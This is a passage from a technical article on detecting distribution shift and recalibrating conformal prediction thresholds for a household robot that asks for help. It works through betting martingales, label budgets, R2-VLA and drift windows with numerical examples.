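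*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) proposes using such martingales to decide when to retrain a model. In tests on wine-quality data, the wealth started to rise sharply soon after the change and reached about 10⁷⁰. It grew fastest where the change did most damage to the model's accuracy. But a martingale can also grow when the model has improved. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on medical spending in which a shift raised coverage and the standard martingale still triggered an alarm.

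In the standard version, new scores join the pool that later scores are compared with, so if laundry stays common for months, its high scores gradually look normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds on an earlier method that compares every new score with a fixed reference set. A finite set never matches the true distribution exactly, so bets could make money from the mismatch even if nothing had changed. The method therefore deducts a small amount from each bet. With 400 reference scores and 95% confidence, the average p-value must differ from 0.5 by more than about 0.07 before a constant bet makes money, and the laundry drift may be smaller than that. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) derives the exact distribution of each new rank given the earlier ranks, and bases its bets on that instead.

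Dependence between tasks can also cause false alarms. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied forecasts of the next 96 values of a time series, where consecutive forecasts were judged on 95 of the same values. In a simulation with no change, the wealth crossed the alarm level in 58 or 59 of 60 runs, compared with 2 or 3 when forecasts shared no values. A household robot that fed every step of a task into the test could have the same problem. Using one score per task is safer, although tasks from the same chaotic afternoon may still depend on each other.

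### Bet on the miss rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas test directly whether the miss rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. They compute an upper confidence bound on the miss rate before deployment and a lower bound on the average miss rate since then. The lower bound stays valid however often someone checks it. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than the tolerance. In a test on image classifiers with prediction sets, they added three levels of fog and tolerated a five-point loss of coverage. Only the thickest fog consistently caused a larger loss. The method also works when labels arrive late.

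A miss rate averaged since the first day responds slowly to a late change. Suppose the robot misses on 11.7% of its tasks for 200 days, and then the growth in laundry raises the rate to 22.8%. The average stays below 15% for another 85 days, so even measuring it perfectly would not reveal the problem before then.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current miss rate instead, again by betting. The household robot's wealth starts at 1, and after each labelled task the test multiplies it by

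1 + λ(miss − 0.15),

where "miss" is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. The bet λ can be anything from 0 up to 1/0.15, or about 6.7, as long as it depends only on earlier tasks. If the chance of a miss is at most 15% on every task, given what happened before, the average factor is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, an alarm at 100 then has at most a 1% chance of ever being false.

The speed of detection depends on λ. If the true miss rate is r, the logarithm of the wealth grows per labelled task by an average of

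r × ln(1 + 0.85λ) + (1 − r) × ln(1 − 0.15λ).

The average growth is largest at λ = (r − 0.15)/(0.15 × 0.85). For a miss rate of 0.40, the best λ is 1.96, so each miss multiplies the wealth by 2.67 and each hit multiplies it by 0.71. Five misses in a row would raise the wealth from 1 to 135. The average growth is 0.183, and the logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so detection takes about 4.6/0.183 = 25 labelled tasks. For the laundry example's miss rate of 0.228, the best λ is 0.61 and the average growth is 0.021, so detection takes about 220 labelled tasks.

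| Bet | Labelled tasks to detect a miss rate of 0.40 | Labelled tasks to detect 0.228 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.96 | 25 | Wealth shrinks on average |
| λ = 0.61 | 42 | 220 |
| Half the starting wealth on each | 29 | 250 |

An owner who doesn't know how bad the change will be should split the starting wealth, since this delays detection only slightly. Timans and colleagues instead calculate λ from the mean and variance of the misses, either all those so far or those in a recent window, and bet nothing while the mean is below the target. Their formula is an approximation, and here it gives bets smaller than the best amount. Even with a good estimate of the miss rate, the test would need about 35 and 240 labelled tasks in the two cases. In their experiments on satellite images from different years, with a target miss rate of 10%, the betting test was the fastest of the methods that controlled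 false alarms.

If every task has a label, detection takes 220 tasks, or 22 days, and the robot makes about 17 more mistakes in that time than its target allows. If only a tenth have labels, detection takes over seven months, with about 170 excess mistakes. The labelled tenth must also be a random sample of all tasks. In the earlier example, every miss was on a task the robot did without asking, so pooling the answers to its questions with a 10% audit would show a miss rate of about 3% instead of 15%.

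Small excesses in the miss rate take longer to detect, because halving the excess roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. A robot with an unlucky calibration set and a miss rate of 0.168 would need about 3,700 labelled tasks, which would take about a year to collect if every task were labelled.

If the robot adjusts its threshold online, these misses show whether the adjustments are working, not whether the original calibration is still valid. Han and colleagues found that an adapting forecaster adjusted to a lasting change so quickly that its errors hardly showed it, while the errors of an unchanged copy stayed high. The owner can likewise keep the original threshold on record and run a second test on the misses that threshold would have produced.

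### When the change comes after a long quiet period

With a fixed bet, the test's wealth shrinks while the robot is doing well. At a miss rate of 0.117 and λ = 0.61, the logarithm of the wealth falls by 36 over 1,000 labelled tasks. If laundry then raises the miss rate to 0.228, the wealth has to recover from that fall first, so detection takes about 1,900 labelled tasks instead of the 220 it would take without the earlier loss.

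Cao's tests prevent this by raising the wealth back to 1 before each bet whenever it has fallen below 1. This weakens the guarantee, because a false alarm will now happen eventually. With an alarm level of A, the average time to a false alarm is at least A labelled tasks. If every task has a label, a level of 100 guarantees an average of only ten days, and a level of 3,600 guarantees about a year. At a level of 3,600, detection takes about 45 labelled tasks for a miss rate of 0.40 and 390 for a miss rate of 0.228.

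Alternatively, the owner can divide the starting wealth into 36 equal parts and start betting with a new part each month for three years, while the unused parts keep their value. A single part has to grow by a factor of 3,600 to bring the total to 100, so detection again takes about 45 or 390 labelled tasks, plus up to a month until the next part starts. That delay seems well worth accepting, because the chance of any false alarm in the three years stays at 1%.

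Liu and colleagues use a similar idea to test whether scores have changed, with a new bet after every observation. The extra evidence needed to detect a change grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period before it, and they prove that no method with this kind of false-alarm guarantee can avoid such growth. An earlier detector with a fixed reference set took about nine times as long when the change came after 4,000 quiet observations. The new detector was two to five times as fast as the older ones when the change came after 4,000 to 8,000 quiet observations.

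### Find out what kind of change it was

WATCH runs two martingales, one on the inputs alone and the other on the scores of the right answers. Once the first detects a change, the second reweights the old scores to match the new inputs, as in weighted conformal prediction. If the reweighting accounts for the new scores, the second martingale's wealth stays low.

In the household example, more laundry would raise the first martingale but not the second, provided the robot estimates the weights well. The family's new rule about mugs would raise only the second. If both rise, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting, as with ironing. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) extends this approach with several learned monitors, each tracking a different set of features.

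Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas on three datasets in which the right answers changed. With the same 1% false-alarm rate, WATCH needed an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect the change, while the other method needed 537 to 803. One likely reason is that a score contains more information than a hit or a miss. However, WATCH's alarm is less specific, because a change that lowers the scores can also trigger it. An owner who gets a WATCH alarm should still test the miss rate before concluding that the robot has become worse.

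The first versions of the paper left out an assumption, and Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with only three observations. The corrected theorem allows each new case to depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. Their experiments test a hypothesis that meets this condition, but a family that reacts to the robot's latest mistake would violate it.

### Ask more often between suspicion and alarm

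A wealth of 3 is weak evidence, because the chance of reaching it is up to one in three even if the miss rate is on target, but it is a good reason to collect labels faster. The false-alarm guarantee remains valid because a task without a label leaves the wealth unchanged and the decision to ask for a label depends only on earlier results.

Suppose the robot audits a random tenth of its tasks until the wealth reaches 3, then asks about every task until the wealth either reaches 100 or falls back to 1. For a miss rate of 22.8%, this shortens the average detection time from about 220 days to 90. The robot asks about everything on roughly 14 of those days, which adds about 75 questions if it normally does six tasks a day without asking. If the miss rate is exactly 15%, each false suspicion makes the robot ask about everything for five days on average, which adds about 30 questions. The faster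 detection seems worth the extra questions, unless they make people answer carelessly.

Cao proves a lower limit on the delay for any rule that uses only past labels to decide when to ask. To a first approximation, the delay is at least the number of tasks needed to gather the evidence if every task were labelled, plus one divided by the normal share of labelled tasks. For the household robot, that is 220 + 10 tasks, or about 23 days. Whether any rule can reach this limit is an open question.

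Monitoring the inputs for changes can remove most of the additional wait. Cao's method labels intensively for a period when the inputs change, but still bases the alarm on labels alone. With a normal labelling rate of 1%, it detected harmful shifts in the income data after about 1,100 to 2,000 cases, while the best rule that ignored the inputs took about three and a half times as long. With a rate of 0.2%, that rule took 12 to 13 times as long as Cao's method.

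The input trigger failed when only the right answers changed. In a second task, predicting travel times, it detected nothing within 200,000 cases in any of 500 runs at the 0.2% rate. A rule based on past labels failed in 2 runs, and a combination of the two failed in 49. The input trigger also requested more than 99% of the labels in Washington, where the model had improved. In a home, a new set of blue mugs could make the robot ask about everything indefinitely. The owner should combine the two triggers and limit how long a change in inputs alone can keep the robot asking.

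### Warning signs that need no labels

The help rate, the size of the prediction sets and the novelty of the inputs are available after every task, so they can give an early reason for the robot to ask for help more often.

| Sign | What it can reveal | What it misses | Harmless changes that set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher help rate or larger sets | Vaguer requests, a room that confuses the model | Confident mistakes, such as taking a vase for a glass | A person who likes to leave choices open |
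| Lower help rate | A threshold that has fallen too far, an overconfident new model | New preferences | Clearer instructions |
| More empty sets | Scenes in which no option stands out | Confident mistakes | A low threshold with a good model |
| Novel inputs | Laundry, ironing, a renovated kitchen | New preferences, a new language model | Blue mugs |

The owner should watch for a fall in the help rate as well as a rise. A drop from 40% to zero, as when the robot learned only from its questions, would be obvious within days. Smaller changes are harder to see because a 40% help rate varies by chance by about six percentage points from week to week.

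Some methods try to estimate the miss rate without labels. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict errors and use its predictions in place of observed errors. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) use signals that tend to be high when the model is wrong. Their guarantee assumes that such a signal gives false warnings about as often after the shift as before, which nobody can check without labels.

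A few true labels can correct an error rate estimated from a model's verdicts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a second model's verdicts on many cases with people's verdicts on a few. The estimated error rate is the average of the model's verdicts plus a correction, which is the average of the true verdict minus the model's verdict on the cases that people judged. Because of this correction, the false-alarm guarantee holds even if the second model is poor.

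One test used a language model answering questions, with one true label and 15 model verdicts at each step. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with true labels alone, about step 500 with model verdicts added, and about step 450 when the verdicts came from the strongest judging model. In an image test, the combined method raised the alarm about 40 steps earlier than true labels alone, while Schirmer and colleagues' method never raised it.

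A household robot could have a stronger language model judge every task from a description of what the robot did. This would probably speed up detection of mistakes such as confusing the bowls. It would not help with the mugs unless someone had told the judging model how the family wants them washed.

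## Decide when to recalibrate and with which data

An alarm signals that the robot misses too often, but the old threshold stays in use until somebody collects new labels and sets a new one. The owner can recalibrate on a fixed schedule, after an alarm, or after every change to the planner or its memory. The table compares these options for a sudden jump in laundry that raises the miss rate from 11.7% to 22.8%.

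| Schedule | Cost | Delay after the jump in laundry | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | The same each month, even if nothing has changed | 30 to 60 days until the threshold rests only on new tasks | Changes between two dates |
| After an alarm | Labels for monitoring, and a new calibration set only when needed | 22 days to the alarm if every task has a label, over seven months if a tenth do, then the time to collect a new set | Shifts too small to set off the alarm, and mistakes made before it |
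| After every change to the planner or its memory | One calibration per update | Never responds | Changes in the home and the family |

The monthly schedule is slow to adapt because the first new threshold after the jump is still calculated partly from tasks that came before it. If the jump comes in the middle of a month, half of that month's labels are out of date.

After an alarm, the robot can ask about every task, which prevents mistakes and supplies labels. After six days it has 60 labels and, with the 99% guarantee, can use the 58th smallest score as its threshold, which has an average coverage of 0.95. After 40 days it has 400 labels and can use the 357th smallest, which has an average coverage of 0.89. The owner should fix both recalibration dates in advance, because if he stops collecting after a lucky week, the threshold will be too low.

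A planner update is the easiest case, since the owner knows when it happens and can keep the old version running until he has calibrated the new one. If the family's tasks and wishes haven't changed, he may not need new labels, because he can run the new model on the old scenarios and compute new scores from the old answers. KnowNo's model generates its own options, however, so someone has to find the right action among the new ones. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) applies a similar idea to online methods, most of which adjust the working rate but leave the old calibration scores unchanged, which slows their response to a shift.

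Each schedule misses different changes, so it makes sense to combine them. The owner can recalibrate after every planner update and every alarm, and also on a calendar schedule to account for drift too slow to set off an alarm.

### R2-VLA: a new threshold after every change to the memory

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) presents R2-VLA, a robot controller that recalibrates whenever its memory changes. The memory holds examples of what an expert did. At each step, the controller looks up the four examples whose camera images most resemble the current one and gives them to a vision-language-action model, which proposes a movement. This lets the robot adapt to new tasks without retraining.

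The examples can also mislead the model, so a small added network estimates how far the proposed movement is from what the expert would do. The researchers trained this network partly on deliberately bad examples, such as ones from the same scene with a different goal. The robot acts if the estimate is at or below a threshold and otherwise asks the expert for the movement.

KnowNo sets its threshold from the scores of correct actions, whereas R2-VLA tests whole task runs:

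1. The researchers choose ten candidate thresholds.
2. The robot attempts all 200 calibration tasks with each candidate, and the researchers count the failures.
3. For each candidate, they compute the probability of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were exactly ε. This is a binomial probability.
4. A candidate passes if this probability is at most 0.05/10, or 0.005. Dividing by ten keeps the chance that any bad candidate passes below 5%.
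5. Among the candidates that pass, the robot uses the one with the lowest help rate.

Each candidate threshold needs its own runs because the threshold affects what the robot does, and therefore which situations it meets later in the task. One calibration thus takes 2,000 runs, which is feasible in a simulator but would take 200 days for a household robot doing ten tasks a day.

During each round of deployment, the robot collects the expert's corrections while its memory and threshold stay fixed. The corrections go into the memory at the end of the round. The same camera image may then bring up different examples and lead to a different movement, so the old threshold is no longer certified. The researchers draw fresh calibration tasks and repeat the whole test. Each of the Q + 1 rounds gets an error allowance of δ/(Q + 1), where δ is 0.05, so the chance that any round uses a threshold with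 too many failures is at most 5%.

R2-VLA was tested with three models on LIBERO, a simulated robot-arm benchmark with four groups of ten tasks. The first target in each row applies to three of the groups, and the second applies to the group of long tasks. The other figures are averages over all four groups.

| Model | Target success rate | Success without help | Success with R2-VLA | Help rate (share of steps) |
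|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 65% / 35% | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| OpenVLA | 75% / 40% | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |
| π0-FAST | 80% / 40% | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |

R2-VLA reached its target in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task group. The exception was 78.9% against a target of 80%, a gap that could be chance, since the standard deviation over 1,000 runs is about 1.3 points. The timing of requests also mattered, as π0-FAST averaged only 65.5% success when it asked equally often but at random steps.

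In the multi-round test, success rose and the help rate fell as the memory grew. After the first memory update, success rates met or exceeded the targets. The certified threshold changed from round to round, and it changed differently for each group of tasks, so no simple correction to the old threshold could have replaced recalibration.

### The condition behind the R2-VLA guarantee

The proof holds even if the memory depends in any way on earlier rounds, but it requires each round's calibration tasks to be drawn independently from the tasks the robot will meet in that round. This is easy in a simulator, where researchers can draw new starting positions at any time. But a family's tasks for next month don't exist yet, so the owner has to calibrate on last month's.

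Suppose the score distribution moves by 0.002 a day, always in the same direction. At the start of the new month, the calibration tasks are 15 days old on average, so coverage can be 3 percentage points lower than the calibration implies. By the end of the month, they are 45 days old on average, and coverage can be 9 points lower.

The experiments do not test this kind of drift, because Liu and colleagues used the same evaluation tasks in every round while the memory and the threshold changed.

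Even without drift, test success rates were lower than the certification rule suggests. To pass at a target of 80%, a threshold must succeed in at least 175 of the 200 calibration runs, or 87.5%. Test success rates for this target were 83.2%, 78.9% and 83.1%. In a variant with 50 calibration runs, a threshold needed 48 successes, or 96%, but test success was between 79% and 84%. Choosing from ten candidate thresholds favours those that did well by chance, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it. The calibration runs may also have been easier than the test runs.

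### How many runs a certificate takes

Certification takes the fewest runs when none of them fail. If the true failure rate were 15%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.85ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 19. If the owner recalibrates every month and divides the 5% equally among 12 rounds, each round gets 0.42% and needs 34 runs. If the owner also compares 20 candidate thresholds in each round, each test gets 0.021% and needs 53 runs.

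| What the owner certifies | Runs needed if none fails | Failures allowed in 400 runs | Chance of passing with 400 runs at a true failure rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, once | 19 | 47 | 89% |
| One threshold in each of 12 rounds | 34 | 41 | 61% |
| 20 candidate thresholds in each of 12 rounds | 53 | 35 | 23% for each candidate |

These minimum numbers are too optimistic for planning. A robot that fails on 10% of its tasks is well within its target, but it completes 19 in a row only 14% of the time and 34 in a row only 3% of the time. If no threshold passes, the robot should ask about everything until the next recalibration attempt.

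A planner like KnowNo's takes fewer runs to certify. Once somebody has labelled the right actions for a task, the owner can tell from the task's score whether any given threshold would have covered it, so the robot doesn't have to repeat the task for each threshold. Raising the threshold also never makes a covered task uncovered. The owner can therefore pick the threshold directly from the sorted scores, without dividing his allowance by 20. With 34 labelled tasks, he would use the highest score. A controller like R2-VLA would need 53 runs for each of the 20 thresholds, or 1,060 in total, which is 106 days of household work.

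Labelling 34 tasks takes about 20 minutes at the speed Ren and colleagues reported for tasks with several steps, but the family needs more than three days to make that many requests, so a monthly schedule can use at most about 300 new tasks per round.

If the family labels only a random tenth of its tasks, the robot gets 30 labels a month, fewer than the 34 it needs to certify any finite threshold on a monthly schedule. With a round every two months, it would have 60 labels per round and need only 30, because the owner would divide the 5% among only six rounds. Here, recalibrating less often gives a better guarantee, unless the home changes quickly.

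More calibration data can also reduce the number of questions a robot asks. When Liu and colleagues increased the calibration set from 50 to 400 runs, π0-FAST's average help rate fell from 55.1% to 45.9%, while its success rate stayed at about 72%. With a small calibration set, the robot has to use a cautious threshold because there isn't enough data to show that a less cautious one is safe.

### Dividing the allowance when nobody knows the number of rounds

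An owner who recalibrates after alarms doesn't know how many rounds there will be, so he can't divide the allowance equally. The proof for R2-VLA adds up the rounds' error probabilities, so it works for any allowances whose sum is at most δ. One suitable sequence gives round q the allowance

δ_q = δ/(q(q + 1)).

For δ = 0.05, the first three rounds get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. Neighbouring terms cancel in the sum because 1/(q(q + 1)) = 1/q − 1/(q + 1), so the total never exceeds 5%, however long the robot is in use.

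The required number of runs grows slowly. If there are no failures, the first round needs 23 runs, the 12th needs 50 and the 60th needs 69. For a robot its owner plans to replace after a year, equal shares would take fewer runs in total, at 34 per round.

The owner could also give every round the full 5%. Each month's threshold would then be valid with 95% probability, but over 12 independent rounds the chance of at least one bad month could reach 46%. The expected number of bad months would be at most 0.6. Some families might accept this in return for fewer questions. With 400 labels, however, the benefit is small, because dividing the allowance among 12 rounds moves the threshold only from the 353rd to the 359th smallest score, which raises average coverage from 0.88 to about 0.90.

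### How far back the calibration data should go

The owner has to decide how many recent tasks to use for recalibration, because fresh tasks are scarce and old ones are out of date. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using what one knows about the speed of the drift to choose the size of this window, or the decay rate if older tasks are given less weight.

Suppose again that the score distribution moves by 0.002 a day. At ten tasks a day, this is 0.0002 per task. In a window of k tasks, the average task is k/2 tasks old, so the drift puts coverage off by about 0.0001k. Chance adds an error with a standard deviation of √(0.15 × 0.85/k). The sum of the two is

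error = 0.0001k + √(0.1275/k).

| Tasks in the window | Days | Error from drift | Error from chance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.5 points | 5.0 points | 5.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.0 points | 3.6 points | 4.6 points |
| 150 | 15 | 1.5 points | 2.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 300 | 30 | 3.0 points | 2.1 points | 5.1 points |
| 400 | 40 | 4.0 points | 1.8 points | 5.8 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10.0 points | 1.1 points | 11.1 points |

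Setting the derivative to zero gives k = (√0.1275/0.0002)^(2/3), or about 147, so a window of about 150 tasks is best. The sum changes little between 100 and 200 tasks, so the owner doesn't need to know the exact speed of the drift.

The calculation assumes that the drift is steady and always in the same direction, that tasks are independent, that every task has a label, and that the owner updates the threshold daily. It also treats coverage above the target as being as bad as coverage below it. An owner who wants to be 95% sure of coverage of at least 0.85 today would have to set the threshold at roughly the 137th smallest of the 150 scores, which gives an average coverage of about 0.91 before the drift.

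If only a tenth of the tasks have labels, the distribution shifts ten times as far between labels. The best window then contains about 32 labels and covers 32 days, and the error rises to 9.5 points. Labelling more tasks would help far more than adjusting the window.

*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) proves a bound with the same two parts. This bound uses the distance to the most outdated distribution in the window instead of the average distance, which would shorten the best window here to about 90 tasks. With either bound, the best window length is proportional to the drift per task raised to the power −2/3, so if the drift becomes eight times as fast, the window should be a quarter as long.

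### Windows that adapt to the drift

An owner rarely knows how fast the scores are drifting, so Han and colleagues use the data to choose the window. For every possible window, their method computes a threshold and checks it against each shorter, more recent window. If the household robot's threshold comes from the last 400 tasks, it should miss on about 15 of the last 100, give or take four. If it misses on 30 of them, the window is probably too long. The method estimates how much error the old data cause, adds the error from chance, and picks the window with the smallest sum. Han and colleagues prove that the result is as good as the best window's, up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

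These constants are large. For 150 tasks and a 10% risk of error, the formula for the chance part gives 17 percentage points, compared with a standard deviation of 2.9. Han and colleagues used smaller constants in their experiments. They also considered only windows whose lengths were powers of two, which saves computation.

The method was tested on 16 years of weekly data on apartment sales in Dubai, with a target coverage of 90%. The test was repeated with four price models, each trained on a different amount of past data. The table shows the average difference between actual and target coverage.

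| Calibration data | Average error across the four price models |
|---|---|
| Latest week | 6.3 points |
| Last 16 weeks | 3.0 to 3.1 points |
| Last 256 weeks | 3.8 to 5.5 points |
| All past weeks | 3.6 to 6.2 points |
| Window chosen by the method | 3.1 to 3.4 points |

A fixed window of 16 weeks was slightly better, but nobody could have known beforehand that 16 weeks was the right length. In a simulation without drift, the method's error was 0.5 points, about the same as when using all the data.

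*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) combines a growing window with an alarm. Its algorithm, DriftOCP, works in rounds of 3, 9, 27 tasks and so on. Each round uses a threshold computed from the round before. After every task, the algorithm checks all stretches of the current round that end with that task. If the number of misses in any stretch is too far from the expected number, the algorithm discards the window and starts again with a round of three. It checks every stretch because periods with too many and too few misses could otherwise cancel out.

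They measure coverage error on every task and add up the errors, so a good week doesn't offset a bad one. If the distribution changes suddenly N times in T tasks, the average error shrinks roughly in proportion to √((N + 1)/T). They prove that no method of this kind can do much better in the worst case. A similar result holds for gradual drift. The proofs require independent tasks and a score for every task, including those the robot does without asking for help.

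A household would have to use a lower alarm level than the one in the proof, and the proof doesn't cover lower levels. With the proof's level, the robot could not raise an alarm during its first 9,840 tasks, or 2.7 years, even if it missed on every one.

Restarts are also risky because coverage is low at first. After the first round, the threshold is the highest of three scores, which gives an average coverage of only 75%. The next threshold, from nine scores, averages 80%. These thresholds suit Liang and colleagues' measure, in which too much coverage is also an error, but a household robot should ask about everything for the first few days after a restart.

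### Why tuning uses up the calibration data

Suppose the owner tries several prompts on 400 labelled scenarios, keeps the one that leads to the fewest questions, and then uses the same scenarios to set the threshold. Because he chose the prompt using these scenarios, it suits them better than it suits new tasks, and the scenarios are no longer exchangeable with new tasks. The guarantee is void, although coverage may still be close to the target.

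Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, study decisions with several stages, such as stock levels along a supply chain, where each stage may refit its scoring model using earlier calibration data. The refitted model can give all the reused cases very low scores. If u cases are reused, f are fresh and the threshold is the r-th smallest score, coverage can be as low as (r − u)/(f + 1).

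For example, suppose the owner adds 100 fresh scenarios to the 400 he used for tuning. The ordinary rule picks the 426th smallest of the 500 scores. In the worst case, all 400 old scores are below this threshold, so it is only the 26th smallest of the fresh scores, and coverage is 26/101, about 26%. To be safe, he would have to use the 486th smallest of the 500. That threshold is never lower than the 86th smallest of the 100 fresh scores, which he could have used without the old data. With no fresh scenarios, only an infinite threshold is safe.

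The loss is usually much smaller in practice. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares tuning and calibrating on the same data with using separate sets. On an image classification task with 1,000 calibration images, sharing the data added negligible coverage error for most methods, including one that adjusts a single temperature, but a large error for two methods that tune many parameters. On a larger dataset, the added error fell by about half as the calibration set grew from 6,000 to 10,000 images. Choosing between a few prompts probably adds little error, but this is not guaranteed.

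Adding calibration scenarios to the robot's memory is much worse, because the memory then contains the answers. The model assigns probabilities close to 1 to the right actions in these scenarios, which lowers their scores and the threshold, so the robot may stop asking about ambiguous requests such as the one with two bowls.

Some data can be used for both training and calibration if the model is stable. A second version of DriftOCP trains on all past data, including the latest round, which it also uses for calibration. Its guarantee requires that replacing one of m training examples changes any prediction by at most a constant divided by m. A robot with a memory doesn't meet this condition, because one correction about handmade mugs is supposed to change its answer completely.

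Yang and colleagues propose an intermediate solution that reuses the same calibration data for several stages and needs fresh data only after the scores have been refitted. Likewise, the household robot can use one set of 400 scenarios to set thresholds for several target failure rates, as long as the model, prompt and memory stay fixed. When the owner changes the prompt, he can choose the new wording using the old scenarios, even if their labels are too out of date for calibration, and then calibrate on tasks from after that choice. He should collect corrections in batches, because every addition to the memory requires another calibration.

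## State what is guaranteed after months of use

Suppose the household robot's manufacturer writes that the robot "gets 85% of its tasks right". The 85% could apply to each new task, to an average over the year, to every distribution shift up to a certain size, or to every period between two recalibrations. Each version needs a different method and different conditions. For anyone to check the claim, the manufacturer has to state the kind of guarantee, the tasks and dates it covers, and the changes that would invalidate it.

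*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that even a guarantee for each new task holds on average over repeated runs, not for an individual run of the robot. An owner who asks for "the bowl" can't conclude that this request has an 85% chance of success, because an easy request may have a 99% chance and an ambiguous one a much lower chance.

KnowNo's 99% guarantee applies to a calibration set of one fixed size, so it isn't enough for an owner who recalculates the threshold whenever a new label arrives. In *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) prove that, under mild conditions, thresholds with a fixed-size guarantee will exceed the allowed miss rate infinitely many times as the set grows. They add a safety margin that holds for all sizes at once. With a 1% risk of error, it makes the household robot ask about everything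 until it has 60 labels. At 400 labels, the threshold is the 369th smallest score instead of the 357th. The margin shrinks as labels accumulate, but the labels must all come from one distribution, so a growing calibration set doesn't protect against drift.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Labels | What ends the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calibration | 85% on each new task, averaged over possible calibration sets | New tasks exchangeable with the calibration tasks | At least 6, once | A change in tasks, wishes or scoring |
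| One calibration, 99% version | 85% on each new task for this robot's own threshold | Independent tasks from one distribution | At least 29, once | The same |
| Growing calibration set | The same, at every date | The same | At least 60, then more as they arrive | The same |
| Separate thresholds for groups | 85% on each new task within each group | Exchangeable tasks within each group | At least 6 per group | A change within a group |
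| Reweighting | 85% on each new task after a change in the inputs | Right answers unchanged, density ratio known | No new ones | New preferences, new kinds of task |
| Robust sets | 85% under every shift up to a radius | Real shift within the radius | Once, more for a larger radius | A larger shift, which costs at most the excess (total variation) |
| Online adjustment | 85% on average over a long time | Truthful feedback | An outcome for every task | Missing or false feedback |
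| Online adjustment with audits | 85% on average over a long time, in expectation | Known label probabilities, unrelated to misses | Random audits | Audits that people ignore |
| Random questions only | A long-run average, in expectation, with a shortfall that shrinks slowly | Tasks that don't depend on what the robot does | Questions on 10% of 1,000 tasks | Tasks that react to the robot |
| Recalibration in rounds | 85% in every round | Calibration tasks from the same distribution as the round's tasks | A fresh set each round | A shift within a round |

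An owner can't simply combine these guarantees. For example, if an online method moves a calibrated threshold, the guarantees in the first rows no longer apply to that threshold.

### What the rates mean for a family

| Target failure rate | Failures per month | Failures per year | Fewest calibration scenarios | Fewest for the 99% guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 45 | about 550 | 6 | 29 |
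| 5% | 15 | about 180 | 19 | 90 |
| 1% | 3 | about 36 | 99 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | about 4 | 999 | 4,603 |

These are averages for a robot that does ten tasks a day. At a 15% failure rate, the monthly count typically varies by about six either way by chance, so a month with 55 failures doesn't disprove the claim.

The counts also include only wrong choices of action. If the robot completed 76% of its tasks, as in the kitchen test by Ren and colleagues, the family would see 72 failed tasks a month instead of 45.

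### A year without a failure

A family might prefer a guarantee that nothing will go wrong for a year. A single failure in 3,650 tasks would break that guarantee, whereas a guarantee about the average lets good weeks offset bad ones.

With a 1% failure rate, the chance of a whole year without a failure is practically zero. For a 95% chance, the robot could fail on only about one task in 71,000, if tasks are independent. Calibrating for that rate would take at least 71,000 or so labelled scenarios, and the family would need more than 19 years to supply them. With only 400, the threshold for that rate is infinite and the robot asks about every task.

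A manufacturer could treat each robot's whole year as one data point. It would observe 19 robots for a year each, label everything and use the highest score as the threshold. If a new customer's year is exchangeable with the other 19, the chance that it contains a higher score is at most one in 20. But the threshold would be the highest of about 69,000 scores. If one family had a request like the one for handmade mugs, with a score of 0.94, the robot would ask whenever a second option had a probability of at least 0.06. Some right actions among the 69,000 would probably score higher, so the robot would ask about nearly everything. It could still fail if a person answered wrongly or if it dropped a cup.

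### What the average hides

A robot can average 85% and still always misunderstand the grandparent or fail at most of the laundry. The average can also hide problems within long tasks. Lin and colleagues tested language-model agents on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that pooling all stages hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

Without further assumptions, the robot can't achieve the ideal of 85% coverage for every possible request in every possible scene, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. The right answer could change abruptly at the input the robot now faces, and no finite calibration set can rule this out if that input has never occurred. Any of the robot's five options could then be right, so each must be in the set at least 85% of the time. The average set would therefore contain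 at least 4.25 options, and the robot would almost always ask for help.

Barber and colleagues therefore consider the weaker goal of 85% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the tasks, including groups nobody has thought of. A simple way to get this is to calibrate for 98.5% coverage overall. The robot then misses on at most 1.5% of all tasks, so even if every miss falls in one group with a tenth of the tasks, that group's miss rate is at most 15%. For the household robot, the threshold moves from the 341st to the 395th smallest score.

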